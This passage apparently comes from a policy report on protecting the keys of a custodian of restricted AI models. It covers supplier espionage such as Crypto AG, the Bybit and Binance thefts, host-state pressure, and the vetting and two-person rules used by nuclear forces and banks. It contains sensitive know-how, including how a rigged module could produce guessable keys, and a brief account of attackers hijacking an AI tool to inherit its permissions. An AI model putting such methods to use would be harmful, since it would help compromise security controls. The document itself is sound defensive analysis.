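A member state can also use an institution's work for its own purposes by supplying the equipment. In the 1990s the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) inspected Iraq's weapons programmes using experts and technology lent by governments. The Clinton administration confirmed in January 1999 that, at UNSCOM's request, it had installed equipment in Iraq to intercept coded radio messages from the Iraqi security services. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, the United States gave UNSCOM the material relevant to disarmament and kept other material. Newspapers, citing sources in the UN secretary-general's office, reported that such information had helped the United States choose targets for its December 1998 air strikes.

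A more serious allegation followed in March. UNSCOM used American equipment to send pictures from its cameras at Iraqi sites to its headquarters in Baghdad. The Washington Post, as Springer, in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, recounts, reported that the technicians who installed this equipment in 1996 had hidden antennas in it to pick up Iraqi military communications. UNSCOM reportedly did not know, and the information had nothing to do with its mandate. The secretary-general and UNSCOM's current and former heads denied any knowledge of the operation. A White House spokesman acknowledged that the United States had gathered intelligence but would not say whether it had kept UNSCOM in the dark, according to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*

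The confirmed facts alone are enough to worry a custodian, because UNSCOM asked one of its strongest supporters for help and could not check what else that supporter was doing with the access. A UN panel recommended using UN employees as inspectors wherever possible, instead of experts on loan. The custodian would likewise need its own engineers, because a government that maintained the key modules for free could learn a lot about them.

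On 31 May 2025 the IAEA told its members that it had "conclusive evidence" that Iran had collected and analysed the agency's highly confidential documents. According to NDTV's *Iran Obtaining Confidential Docs Shows Poor Cooperation*, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said that the collection dated back a few years and that the documents were not Iranian papers that Israel had seized. In its reply, published in the IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Iran called the charge slanderous and unproven and accused the agency of relying on fabricated Israeli intelligence.

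Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites that June. Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, later said that only the IAEA had held information about the first site struck, a fuel plant (Iran International, *Iran says strikes on nuclear sites undermined UN watchdog's credibility*, 2025). Iran International also reported that an Iranian member of parliament called the inspectors spies and said searches had found microchips in their shoes. Grossi said that claims the agency had passed information to Israel were "lies" and that the attacked sites were well known (The Jerusalem Post, 2025).

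Neither side has published evidence that would let outsiders settle the matter. Grossi's answer is more convincing for Iran's well-known enrichment sites than for the fuel plant, but Israel could have learned of that plant in many other ways. The suspicion still did damage, and Iran suspended cooperation with the agency in July. A custodian's records might show which data centres hold the most dangerous models, and a member at war would want that list to choose targets. The custodian could reduce both the danger and the suspicion by collecting only what it needs to know about each site to release a key.

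### The supplier that two spy agencies owned

Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries, including Iran, India and Pakistan. Miller (2020), in *The intelligence coup of the century*, drew on an internal CIA history and a parallel German account to show that the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly owned the company. From 1970 the Americans and their German partners controlled its hiring, weakened its algorithms and chose its sales targets. At times in the 1980s its machines accounted for roughly 40 percent of the foreign government messages that American codebreakers decoded. The BND left the operation in the early 1990s, and the CIA continued it until 2018.

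The CIA and the BND declined to comment, but American and German officials did not dispute that the documents were authentic. *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), the report of the Swiss parliamentary delegation that oversees the country's intelligence services (GPDel), also judged the CIA history authentic. It confirmed that foreign services had owned the company and that the company had exported "weak" devices, whose encryption an informed attacker could break with realistic effort.

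Background checks on the company would probably not have exposed its owners. Its salesman in Iran, arrested there in 1992, did not know he was selling rigged machines. Swiss federal police investigated the company in 1994 and 1995 and gave up without establishing who owned it. Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known since late 1993 and had begun to use the machines' weaknesses to read other countries' messages. It told neither the then defence minister nor the parliamentary delegation. A custodian's host government could therefore vouch for a local supplier in good faith and be wrong.

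GPDel concluded that Crypto had never sold weak devices to the Swiss authorities. It thought it important that the authorities could examine the devices and even influence their design, which was possible only because Crypto developed and built them in Switzerland. In its view, buying encryption from foreign suppliers would be irresponsible for the Swiss government. An international custodian cannot avoid foreign suppliers, because any supplier will be foreign to most of its members. According to Miller, the Soviet Union and China escaped spying through Crypto's devices by never buying them. Russian and Chinese members of a custodian would be just as wary of an American hardware security module, and American members of a Chinese one.

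A rigged module could compromise keys without transmitting anything, by generating ones that its maker can guess. For example, it might produce 256-bit keys, as advertised, but calculate each one from a hidden starting number that has only 40 random bits. An outsider would still face 2^256 possible keys, but the maker, who knows the calculation, would have to try only 2^40 starting numbers, or about 1.1 trillion. A computer that tests a billion a second would get through them all in about 18 minutes. The keys would pass ordinary statistical tests of randomness, and splitting them into shares afterwards would not help, because the maker could find the whole key without any shares.

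The custodian can guard against predictable keys by combining random numbers from several modules of different makes. The combined key is unpredictable as long as at least one module is sound. Each module has to commit to its number before it receives the others, or the last one could output a number that produces a key its maker already knows.

### Honest signers and false screens

Even sound modules will carry out a harmful instruction if honest people approve it. On 21 February 2025 thieves took about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai, without stealing any of its keys. Bybit kept the money in a wallet that required several people to sign each transfer. The thieves broke into the computer of a developer at Safe, which supplied the wallet's software, and altered the web page where Bybit's staff reviewed transactions. The altered code took effect only for particular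 wallets, so Safe's other customers had no reason to notice it.

The signers, including the chief executive, Ben Zhou, saw a routine transfer to a correct address. The instruction they actually signed gave the thieves control of the wallet by replacing the program that ran it. Separate hardware devices kept the signers' private keys secret, but the devices' small screens did not show in plain terms what the instruction would do. Within days the FBI blamed North Korea.

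At a custodian, the screen might show a request to release a model to a licensed laboratory for ten days of safety tests, while the module receives an instruction to accept five new key holders. If the existing key holders approved it, they would hand over control of every later decision. The custodian should therefore treat changes to the rules, the software or the list of key holders differently from ordinary requests. It could require more approvals and a longer wait for these changes, and the modules could refuse to process them on the same day as ordinary requests.

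In late October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, another cryptocurrency exchange, roughly four times what Bybit had lost. The FBI again blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Futurism reported in November that, according to Binance's own investigation, the hackers had prepared for months, used sham job interviews and hijacked an AI tool. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that only the use of the tool, which was one of Binance's own, was new and that the other steps needed no AI.

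In an earlier theft, a North Korean hacker posed as a recruiter and contacted an employee of Ginco, a Japanese wallet company, the FBI said in December 2024. The hacker sent the employee a malicious program disguised as a test for job applicants. The hackers later used the access it gave them to tamper with a genuine request from a Ginco customer, the exchange DMM Bitcoin, and stole $308 million. The employee may have told nobody at work about the approach, since few people tell their employer that they are looking for another job. A custodian could give its staff a separate computer for outside interviews and tests, and promise not to hold an interview against anyone who reports it.

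An attacker who hijacks an AI tool gains all of its permissions. An assistant that can read every calendar and draft key requests would be more useful to an attacker than most members of staff. The custodian could limit the tool to files that its user is already allowed to see, and should also keep it out of the systems that prepare or display requests. A key holder who reads only an AI summary of a request is relying on one more display that an attacker can alter.

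### What a host state can do

A custodian's buildings will stand on territory that some government controls. An agreement with that host government usually makes the premises inviolable, meaning that its officials may not enter without permission. Under the 1947 agreement on the UN's headquarters in New York, for example, American officials need the secretary-general's consent. Inviolability should prevent an open police search, but it does not stop anyone from using radio equipment in a car parked next door to spy on the custodian, or remove listening devices that builders hid in the walls before the staff moved in.

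China paid for and built the African Union's headquarters in Addis Ababa, which opened in 2012. Le Monde reported in 2018 that the building's computer system had sent its data to servers in Shanghai every night for five years, and that a search had found hidden microphones. China and the African Union's leadership denied the report, and nobody has published proof. A custodian should still decline a free building, or at least have engineers from several rival states watch the construction.

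The host also controls the electricity, and a power cut would keep the custodian from using the modules it holds there. The UN agreement obliges the American authorities to treat an interruption as seriously as one affecting essential government agencies, but it cannot guarantee supply. Generators help only while the host lets fuel through. A government prepared to break the agreement could also seize the modules. A well-designed module erases its key when someone tampers with it, which would protect the secret but lose a share of it.

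Visas give the host a quieter means of pressure. In 1988 the United States refused one to the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat, and the UN General Assembly moved its debate to Geneva so that he could speak. In 2025 it denied visas to Palestinian officials before the Assembly's annual meeting, and President Mahmoud Abbas had to speak by video. A key holder who has to be in the room with a module cannot take part by video. If a decision needs five of seven key holders, the host could block it by delaying three visas and say that paperwork caused the delay.

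The host can reach local employees most easily, as the detentions of UN staff in Yemen showed. Electricians and cleaners sent by a contractor may not even have legal immunity. The custodian could keep local contractors away from the modules, but it would still depend on them for the lifts, air conditioning and locks.

Yet the custodian would also need the host's protection. Dutch intelligence, not the OPCW's own guards, stopped the Russian team in 2018, and the Netherlands helped the ICC respond to the 2023 intrusion. JURIST's *Netherlands dispatch* (2025) points out that the host's duty to facilitate the court's smooth functioning does not clearly include preventing cyberattacks, and that the Dutch cybersecurity agency has limited authority over independent courts. A custodian's agreement with its host could explicitly include a duty to prevent cyberattacks. But to catch spies around the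 building, the host's intelligence services would have to watch it, and they would learn who visits and when. A state with little use for restricted models would be a safer host, though its services might share what they learn with an ally, as Switzerland's did in the Crypto case.

A government can also cut off a service that a custodian abroad relies on. After the United States imposed sanctions on the ICC's prosecutor, Karim Khan, in February 2025, the Associated Press reported that he had lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the court. A custodian that ran its approval system on one company's cloud could lose the use of its keys if that company's government ordered the company to stop serving it.

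### Several suppliers

If a key needs five of seven modules, the custodian could limit itself to two from any supplier, so that no single supplier could use the key or block it. This would take at least four suppliers. Suppose each supplier has an independent 10 percent chance of being under hostile control. If one supplier provides all seven modules, the chance of a disclosure failure is 10 percent, as is the chance of a denial failure. If four suppliers provide two, two, two and one, an attacker would need to control at least three suppliers to use the key, and the chance of disclosure falls to about 0.4 percent, even if all the hostile owners cooperate. Any two suppliers could block the key, so the chance of denial falls only to about 5 percent.

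The calculation is too optimistic if the suppliers share parts. In 2017 researchers led by a team at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic showed that a flaw in software from the chip maker Infineon let attackers work out some private keys from the matching public ones. Many brands of security token and computer used the software, as did some 750,000 Estonian identity cards. Nobody suggests that the flaw was deliberate, but it went undetected during official security certification. The custodian would have to trace the chips and software inside each module, and the owners of the companies that made them, instead of counting brands.

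Using more suppliers also gives an attacker more targets. With four, there is a 34 percent chance that at least one is hostile. That risk is acceptable if a bad module can only misuse its own share, but not if it can infect the others through a shared network or update system.

### Joint inspection

Rival states already have experience designing equipment that neither trusts the other to build. To check that an object is a nuclear warhead before its owner dismantles it, inspectors may need to measure its radiation, but the measurement could reveal the weapon's design. Engineers therefore put the detector behind an information barrier, which shows the inspectors only a pass or a fail. The owner fears the device will leak secrets, and the inspectors fear the owner has rigged it to pass anything. The United Kingdom and Norway began working on such a device together in 2007, so that each could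 examine the design.

A common proposal is to make more devices than anyone needs and let the inspectors choose at random which ones to use and which to take apart. A custodian could do this with its modules. If it bought 20 and its members' engineers dismantled 10 at random, a supplier who had rigged only one would have a 50 percent chance of escaping notice. But a supplier needs five rigged modules in use to meet a threshold of five. The chance that all 10 dismantled modules come from the 15 sound ones is

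C(15, 10) / C(20, 10) = 3,003 / 184,756,

or about 1.6 percent.

Random selection works against a supplier who tampers with some devices, but it would not have exposed a flaw in the standard design, because each dismantled module would have matched the others. Inspectors would have to understand the design itself, and a modern chip has too many components to examine them all. Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser of Princeton University proposed in 2019 that warhead inspectors use processors from the 1970s. These are simple enough to study, and their makers could not have rigged them for a purpose nobody had thought of yet. A key module needs more computing power than that, but it could still do far less than a commercial one. It only needs to hold a share, check approvals and apply the share, and every extra feature gives inspectors more to examine.

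Inspection also has to continue after installation. UNSCOM's technicians reportedly hid their antennas while installing equipment that the inspectors wanted, and the thieves who robbed Bybit changed software that had worked properly for years. Engineers from at least two rival states should be present whenever anyone repairs a module or updates its software. A government may object that its rivals would learn how to attack similar modules it uses at home, so the custodian would probably need a design that no member uses for its own secrets.

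### Offline modules and independent displays

An attacker in another country cannot send commands to a module that has no network connection, so the custodian could keep its modules offline in a guarded room and carry requests in on fresh discs. This would take hours instead of seconds, but the delay hardly matters if each request has to wait a week anyway. Malware can still reach offline computers. Stuxnet, which damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, could spread to them on USB drives. Keeping a module offline also does not protect a guessable key, which the module's maker can work out in its own laboratory.

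The Bybit theft would probably have failed if the signers had checked the instruction on a device independent of Safe's web page that showed in plain language what the instruction would do. Each key holder at a custodian could have such a device, with software from a different team. It would read the exact instruction that the module will carry out and show the model, destination, purpose and time limit. The key holder would compare these with a paper copy from the people who assessed the request.

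Having more key holders gives better protection against false instructions when each one checks independently. Suppose each of seven key holders has a 70 percent chance of noticing a false instruction on an independent display. If all seven instead rely on one altered screen, nobody notices. With independent displays and five approvals required, the false instruction goes through only if no more than two people notice it, which has a probability of about 3 percent. If a single objection is enough to pause the request, all seven have to miss the error, and the probability falls to about one in 4,600. However, people who approve dozens of requests a week will become less attentive, so the custodian could occasionally include a harmless false request to test how many notice.

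## Vetting and monitoring the people who hold keys

An independent display helps only if the person reading it wants to stop a false request. The custodian therefore has to choose its key holders carefully and notice if one of them later gets into trouble. The United States runs two reliability programmes for people who handle nuclear weapons, its intelligence agencies investigate everyone they employ, and banks screen anyone who will handle other people's money.

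### Two nuclear reliability programmes

The Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) covers members of the US armed forces, civilians and contractors who work with nuclear weapons or the systems that control them. The Department of Defense manual *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015, last amended in 2022) requires a certifying official in the unit to decide whether each candidate is reliable. The official checks the background investigation for the candidate's security clearance, reads the personnel file, gets medical advice on the health records and interviews the candidate in person.

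Investigators repeat the background check every five years. Everyone in the programme takes drug tests, and some people in nuclear command and control also face random polygraph tests, according to ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025). Between investigations, the certifying official must observe members often, and members must report anything about themselves or one another that could affect reliability.

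Only a few things disqualify a person automatically, including selling illegal drugs, ever having taken a drug that can cause flashbacks, failing alcohol treatment and losing a security clearance. The certifying official weighs debts, unexplained wealth, crimes and mental illness case by case, and can also remove someone over a loss of confidence alone. A second official reviews every permanent removal.

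The US Energy Department, which is responsible for building the warheads, has a stricter timetable. According to the department's *What Is the HRP?*, people in its Human Reliability Program (HRP) must requalify every 12 months. A supervisor reviews their conduct, a doctor examines them, a psychologist interviews them and a security specialist reviews their file. They also take at least one unannounced drug test and one unannounced alcohol test each year, and a psychological test every third year. The current rule in the eCFR, the online code of US federal regulations, also excludes anyone who has used a hallucinogen in the past five years. Before adding a new type of post to the programme, managers have to consider whether tighter physical or administrative controls would make adding it unnecessary. A custodian could use the same test to limit how many people it has to vet.

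An HRP supervisor who has good reason to doubt someone's reliability must take that person off sensitive work at once and explain why in writing within 24 hours. The removal is provisional and does not in itself affect pay. A custodian that guarantees the salaries of officials who report threats could apply the same rule.

The PRP also has a way to suspend people without revealing why. A member who has been sexually assaulted can report it confidentially, and a medical officer can then have her suspended without telling the certifying official about the assault. A custodian's doctor could do the same for an official under threat, so that a colleague informing for the attackers would learn only that she was on leave. Some staff would abuse the option, as members of American nuclear units have done by claiming stress to escape unpleasant duties, but a few needless absences would do less harm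 than a coerced approval.

### Clearances and bank checks

Applicants to American intelligence agencies fill in a long questionnaire about their homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts and drug use. Investigators compare the answers with official records and interview people who know the applicant. The CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA) also use polygraphs. Each agency then weighs the results under 13 government-wide guidelines on matters such as foreign influence, money and alcohol.

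For decades, US investigators repeated background investigations about every five years for people with top secret clearances. In the early 2020s the government largely replaced the repeat investigations with continuous vetting, in which computers regularly check arrest, credit and other records. In reports to Congress during the 2010s, intelligence agencies said they refused clearances at rates ranging from under 1 percent to several percent. They revoked existing clearances less often.

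Banks mainly check applicants for a record of dishonesty. US law bars people convicted of crimes such as theft, fraud or money laundering from working at an insured bank unless the regulator consents, although a 2022 law exempts many offences more than seven years old. British banks must certify each year that staff in certain posts are fit and proper, and must ask for references covering the previous six years. After hiring people, banks monitor their transactions and computer use more closely than their private lives.

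| | PRP | HRP | Intelligence clearance | Bank screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main checks | Background, health, conduct, interview | The same, plus psychological tests | Background, foreign ties, finances, often a polygraph | Criminal record, references, sometimes credit |
| How often | Every 5 years, with constant observation | Every year | Formerly about every 5 years, now continuous | At hiring; yearly for some British posts |
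| Typical grounds for exclusion | Drugs, alcohol, misconduct, loss of confidence | Drugs, impairment, security concerns | Foreign influence, debt, dishonesty, drugs | Crimes of dishonesty |
| Who decides | Certifying official in the unit | Energy Department manager | The agency | The bank, within legal limits |
| Published removals | About 3 to 5 percent a year, 1975–1990 | Not routinely published | Revocations rarer than refusals | No general figure |

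*Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (Abrams, 1991) reports that the US Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) covered 119,625 people in 1975 and removed 5,128 of them, or 4.3 percent. The rate had fallen to about 3 percent by the late 1980s, which Abrams attributed mainly to the military's introduction of drug testing and "zero tolerance" in 1981. Drug abuse accounted for 30 percent of removals over the whole period, and most of the rest were for behavioural problems, convictions, poor attitude or alcohol. Espionage was not one of the categories. The programme had shrunk to 10,603 certified people by the end of 2016, according to *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2017), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO. By then the Air Force had moved its security forces to a separate programme.

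A custodian would sometimes have to remove even honest key holders. If each of seven had a 4 percent chance of removal in a given year, the custodian would lose at least one in about a quarter of years. It would need vetted reserves, or it would have to appoint replacements before investigators had finished vetting them. The US nuclear Personnel Reliability Program allows such interim appointments but prohibits pairing two interim people in a two-person team. A custodian with a five-of-seven threshold could similarly allow no more than two provisional key holders at a time, so that the other five could still use the key without them.

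### The base-rate problem

A reliability programme looks for people who are unwell, careless or in debt. Finding a spy is harder, because spies are rare and try to look normal. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a report by the US National Research Council, illustrated the problem with a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. It assumed a polygraph more accurate than the research supports. Examiners can set the test to catch most spies or to accuse few innocent people.

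| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Spies caught, out of 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Innocent people flagged, out of 9,990 | 1,598 | 39 |
| Chance that a flagged person is a spy | 0.5 percent | 5 percent |

On the sensitive setting, 16 percent of innocent people fail. At a custodian with 200 staff and one spy, that would be about 32 innocent people. The spy would have an 80 percent chance of failing too, but if that happened, the custodian couldn't tell from the results which of the 33 was the spy. A custodian with no spy would also have about 32 failures, so it could learn almost nothing from the number of failures about whether it had one. On the strict setting, about one innocent person would fail, but the spy would have an 80 percent chance of passing.

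The National Research Council found that the proportion of spies among the people tested (the base rate) affects these results far more than the test's accuracy or the choice of setting. The same polygraph can be useful to police who are already fairly sure that one of two suspects is guilty.

Suspending everyone who failed could cause a denial failure. If all seven key holders were honest and took the sensitive test, there would be a 70 percent chance that at least one failed and about a 9 percent chance that three or more did. Suspending three would block a five-of-seven key. The National Research Council advised agencies that use polygraph screening to treat a failure only as a reason for further investigation, never as grounds for action against an employee. This would be easier for a custodian with 33 people to investigate than for a large agency with 1,606.

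Real results would probably be worse. The 57 studies behind the accuracy estimates concerned specific incidents, typically mock crimes, while screening relies on vague questions such as whether a person has ever revealed secrets. A trained spy may also be able to control the reactions the machine measures. The Council also found some evidence that truthful people can react as liars are expected to if they belong to a stigmatised group or are already under suspicion. At a custodian, this could lead to more false accusations against nationals of whichever state the examiners distrusted.

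Polygraphs may still deter some spies and prompt some confessions, if people believe in them. But the arithmetic applies to any test of similar accuracy, including software that looks for unusual behaviour on computers. If such software wrongly flagged 1 percent of honest employees each week, a custodian with 200 staff would have about 100 false alarms a year. Investigators who had found nothing in the first 90 might not examine the next one carefully.

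### What cleared people can hide

Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985, and the Soviet authorities executed at least ten of the agents he betrayed. He passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991. His salary never exceeded $70,000, but he paid $540,000 in cash for a house and drove a Jaguar to work. He said his wife's family in Colombia was rich. A colleague who doubted this reported his spending in 1989. According to the Senate intelligence committee's 1994 report, the CIA investigator who looked into this was soon busy with a training course and other work. The FBI arrested Ames in February 1994, more than four years after the colleague's report.

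Ana Montes spied for Cuba because she opposed American policy in Latin America, and she took no salary for it, so a check of her finances would not have exposed her. Cuban intelligence recruited her in 1984, a year before she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service. She became the DIA's leading analyst on Cuba and passed a polygraph in 1994. She memorised documents at work and typed them up at home, so a guard searching her bag would have found nothing. A key holder could also memorise a 256-bit share, which can be written as 24 ordinary words, so no key holder should ever see a share.

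A colleague of Montes reported his suspicions about her in 1996. A DIA investigator interviewed her and dropped the matter, but four years later he heard that the FBI was looking for an unidentified Cuban agent and realised that she fitted the description. The FBI arrested her in September 2001. Investigators had focused on Ames after noticing that large deposits in his bank accounts followed his meetings with a Soviet diplomat.

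Ames spied for money and Montes out of divided loyalties, the two most common motives in Herbig's study of American spies. In both cases a colleague noticed something years before the arrest, and investigators eventually caught the spy by combining that suspicion with other evidence. A custodian would need a small team that could review bank records, travel, computer logs and colleagues' reports together. That team would be an obvious target for recruitment, so its members should come from rival states and hold no keys.

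### Why organisations ignore warnings

The American security scholars Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan collected failures of this kind in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014). They warned managers not to assume that background checks will solve the problem, that staff will recognise warning signs, or that serious insider threats happen only in other organisations. One of their cases is Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist who shot 13 people dead at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2009. Colleagues had heard him defend suicide bombing, but his superiors gave him good evaluations and promoted him. The FBI knew that he had written to an extremist preacher, but nobody connected this with what his colleagues had heard.

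Abrams described similar lapses at the Bangor submarine base in Washington State, where 1,024 people belonged to the PRP. In January 1989 an 18-year-old marine who guarded nuclear weapons shot himself in a watchtower. For weeks he had talked about killing himself and claimed to be the reincarnation of a soldier killed in Vietnam, but nobody reported him. A year later Shyam Drizpaul, who helped operate a submarine's nuclear missiles, murdered two crewmates and a shop assistant before killing himself. Acquaintances knew that he drank heavily, carried an unregistered gun and claimed to be a trained assassin, but his superiors never heard about it.

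People who notice warning signs in a colleague often have reasons to keep quiet. A report may end a friend's career, and a manager who removes a specialist has to find another. A security clearance can add to the problem if colleagues assume that someone else has already looked into anything odd. Compliance work can also distract from monitoring. According to GAO, reviews in 2014 found that frequent, intrusive inspections had left nuclear units more focused on preparing for inspectors than on making sure that people were reliable.

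An international custodian would have another reason to stay silent, since accusing an American or Chinese key holder could cause a diplomatic incident. Its director might prefer to let the person's contract run out. To make this harder, the custodian could send every report to a panel with members from several countries and require a written reason for closing a case. It could also have a volunteer show a warning sign, such as asking about a colleague's travel plans, to test whether anyone reports it.

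### Vetting without a state

The American programmes rely on powers that an international body lacks. A custodian could ask applicants for references and diplomas, but it could not search police, tax or bank records in their home countries unless their governments agreed. The PRP also requires allegiance to the United States, and no government keeps records that would show allegiance to an international organisation.

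When hiring staff, the IAEA can check qualifications and past employment, and it binds employees to confidentiality, but it has no investigative service of its own. The states it inspects can also refuse individual inspectors. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several experienced inspectors, about a third of the core group working there, according to the agency's director general.

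NATO requires people to get a clearance from their own country's security authority before they see the alliance's secrets. In the European Union's institutions, the home country investigates and the institution then decides whether to grant access. Both systems depend on the home government wanting to keep the secrets safe. Relying on the home country can fail even among allies, as the Simm case in Estonia showed.

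The US Department of Defense goes further, requiring allied countries whose personnel have access to US nuclear weapons in Europe to run reliability programmes equivalent to the PRP. A custodian could set a similar common standard. But the United States can withhold its weapons from an ally that falls short, while a custodian could hardly turn away one of the treaty's main parties.

Relying on a hostile government's certificate could increase the share of its agents among the applicants who pass vetting. Suppose 5 percent of the applicants from one country secretly work for its intelligence service. The government clears all of them, but only 60 percent of the honest applicants, because it rejects anyone who seems too independent. Agents then make up about 8 percent of those cleared. A home government's approval is useful evidence about an applicant's convictions and debts, but it is no evidence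 that the applicant will resist that government.

### Cross-vetting and vetoes

Rival states could check one another's candidates instead. The United States and China, for example, each have strong reason to look for intelligence officers among the other's nominees, and each may know things about those nominees that the other would not disclose. If American intelligence knew that a Chinese nominee was an intelligence officer using a false name, the United States could easily object, though it might have to hide how it knew.

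A state that investigates a candidate may find a weakness and keep it for later use. If its intelligence service discovered an undisclosed affair or gambling debt, it could approve the candidate because it expected to blackmail them. The employer could reduce this danger by asking candidates to disclose such matters to its own security staff first. A blackmailer would have little leverage over someone whose employer and spouse already knew about an affair.

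Rivals may also object to candidates for being competent or hard to influence. An unlimited veto would let one state keep posts empty, as the United States did with the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, which heard appeals in trade disputes. The body had seven seats and needed three members for each case. The United States blocked appointments from 2017, and by December 2019 only one member was left, so the body could take no new appeals. A custodian that lost its key holders this way would suffer a denial failure without anyone being arrested or bribed.

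Limited objections would be safer. The custodian could publish a shortlist of 20 qualified candidates for seven posts and let each of two rival blocs strike out four without giving reasons. It would then draw seven of the remaining 12 by lot, subject to the limits on nationality. If three of the 12 were secretly working for one state, a simple draw would have only a 16 percent chance of appointing all three, which would be enough to block a key that requires five of the seven holders. Existing key holders should stay in office until their successors are ready, so that no state gains by delaying the process.

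### Vetting files as a means of coercion

Vetting files record the addresses that kidnappers look for, the debts that bribers look for, and illnesses and affairs that a blackmailer could use. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had stolen background investigation records on 21.5 million people. About 1.8 million of them had not applied for a clearance, and were mostly applicants' spouses or partners. The hackers also took the fingerprints of 5.6 million people, who can't change them as they would a password. American officials blamed China, which denied responsibility.

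Stolen files can also expose people who are not in them. The Washington Post reported that the CIA withdrew officers from the American embassy in Beijing after the theft, because China could compare the embassy's staff with State Department records and look for missing names.

A thief may not need a computer to steal personnel files. In 2024 Politico reported that paper files on senior officials at Europol, the EU's police agency, had disappeared from a secure storage room in The Hague. The missing files included that of the agency's director, Catherine De Bolle. Europol noticed the loss in September 2023. A member of the public had found some of the files in the city and handed them to the police.

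Once its panel had decided to appoint someone, a custodian could record the decision and its conditions and destroy most of the interview notes. This would make it harder to notice changes at the next review, so the custodian might have to keep some financial and family details. It could encrypt these separately for each person and store them away from the list of key holders. If a file went missing, the custodian should tell the official concerned at once and help her relatives, because an attacker might contact them first.

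### What AI companies do

AI companies have recently tightened their personnel security. *OpenAI reportedly hires from the CIA as foreign spies target AI labs* (Constantin, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI had installed turnstiles and tented off areas of its offices. Meta kept its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other staff could not enter, and even senior vice-presidents needed approval to visit. Anthropic told the newspaper that it used strict vetting, access controls and monitoring for insider risk. The companies publish few details about these measures, and none has published figures on how many people they exclude.

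OpenAI employees had complained about weak controls for years, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story based on five people familiar with the matter. They said anyone with access to the company's code could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that it kept much of its most sensitive work in separate, restricted stores and that the shared code did not include model weights. One source said OpenAI had moved a quarter of its production engineers to improving security infrastructure in August 2026, the month before Alfozan allegedly planted the recorder.

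A 2026 RAND report on protecting AI know-how, by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, sets out levels of security that companies would need against increasingly capable attackers. The third level, meant to stop crime syndicates and disgruntled employees, includes screening new staff, spot checks and software to detect unusual behaviour. The fourth, meant to stop most operations by leading state services, extends to employees' private lives. Staff would have to report relationships, follow strict rules on foreign travel, let the company review their publications, and work remotely only from approved places. The company could also plant slightly different false details in different people's documents so that it could trace a leak to its source.

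Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expected measures at the fourth and fifth levels to change how organisations work, and thought some might be impossible without a government's help. A custodian would need at least the fourth level, because its most likely opponents are state intelligence services, but it could not apply every measure as a company would. For example, it could hardly stop a Chinese or Indian official from visiting her parents, but it could ask her to register the trip, and it could suspend her credential until she returned and interview her afterwards.

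Mandatory holidays, one of the fourth-level measures, have long been common in banking. American regulators encourage banks to make staff in sensitive posts take two consecutive weeks off each year. An employee hiding a fraud often has to be at work to keep it hidden, and a stand-in may notice it. The custodian could require the same of key holders and the administrators who maintain their credentials, as long as no more than two of the seven key holders were away at once.

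## Two-person rules in nuclear forces, banks and code rooms

Vetting will miss some disloyal people, and others will come under pressure after passing it. Nuclear forces, banks and military code rooms therefore try to ensure that nobody, however well vetted, is alone with what they guard.

### What the second person must be able to do

In US government use, two-person control means that at least two authorised people watch and control an object at all times. The glossary entry *two-person control* from NIST, the American standards agency, also requires each person to be "capable of detecting incorrect or unauthorized procedures" in the task. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* describes this rule as the most important procedural protection for nuclear weapons.

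Two-person rules are hard to apply because the second person must be able to detect misuse. A security guard watching an engineer service a hardware security module would notice if she stole it, but not if she typed a command that added a new key holder. The second person therefore needs nearly the same training as the engineer. A custodian would have to vet and pay two experts for every sensitive job, and each extra expert is another person an attacker could recruit.

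The U.S. Air Force's nuclear safety instruction, *DAFI 91-101* (2020), requires both members of a team to belong to the reliability programme and to know the task's safety requirements. Each must intervene at once to stop a wrong act, and must report it. Briefly losing sight of a colleague does not break the rule if she had no opportunity to tamper with anything. Staff who control the entrance cannot count as the second person for someone inside.

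The instruction also bars people with certain knowledge from these teams, including anyone with access to Sigma 14, a category of secrets about ways to set off a weapon without authority. Similarly, a custodian could bar engineers who know how to defeat a module's protections from the teams that handle working modules.

### Launch keys and the second crew

Two officers in an underground launch centre control a group of American Minuteman missiles. When a launch order arrives, both must check that it is genuine by comparing it with sealed codes. They keep the codes in a safe with two locks, and neither officer can open both. At Delta One, a former launch centre in South Dakota, each officer would then have taken a launch key, and the two would have turned their keys at the same time. The switches were 12 feet apart, so one person could not turn both, according to the National Park Service's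 *Countdown to Doomsday*.

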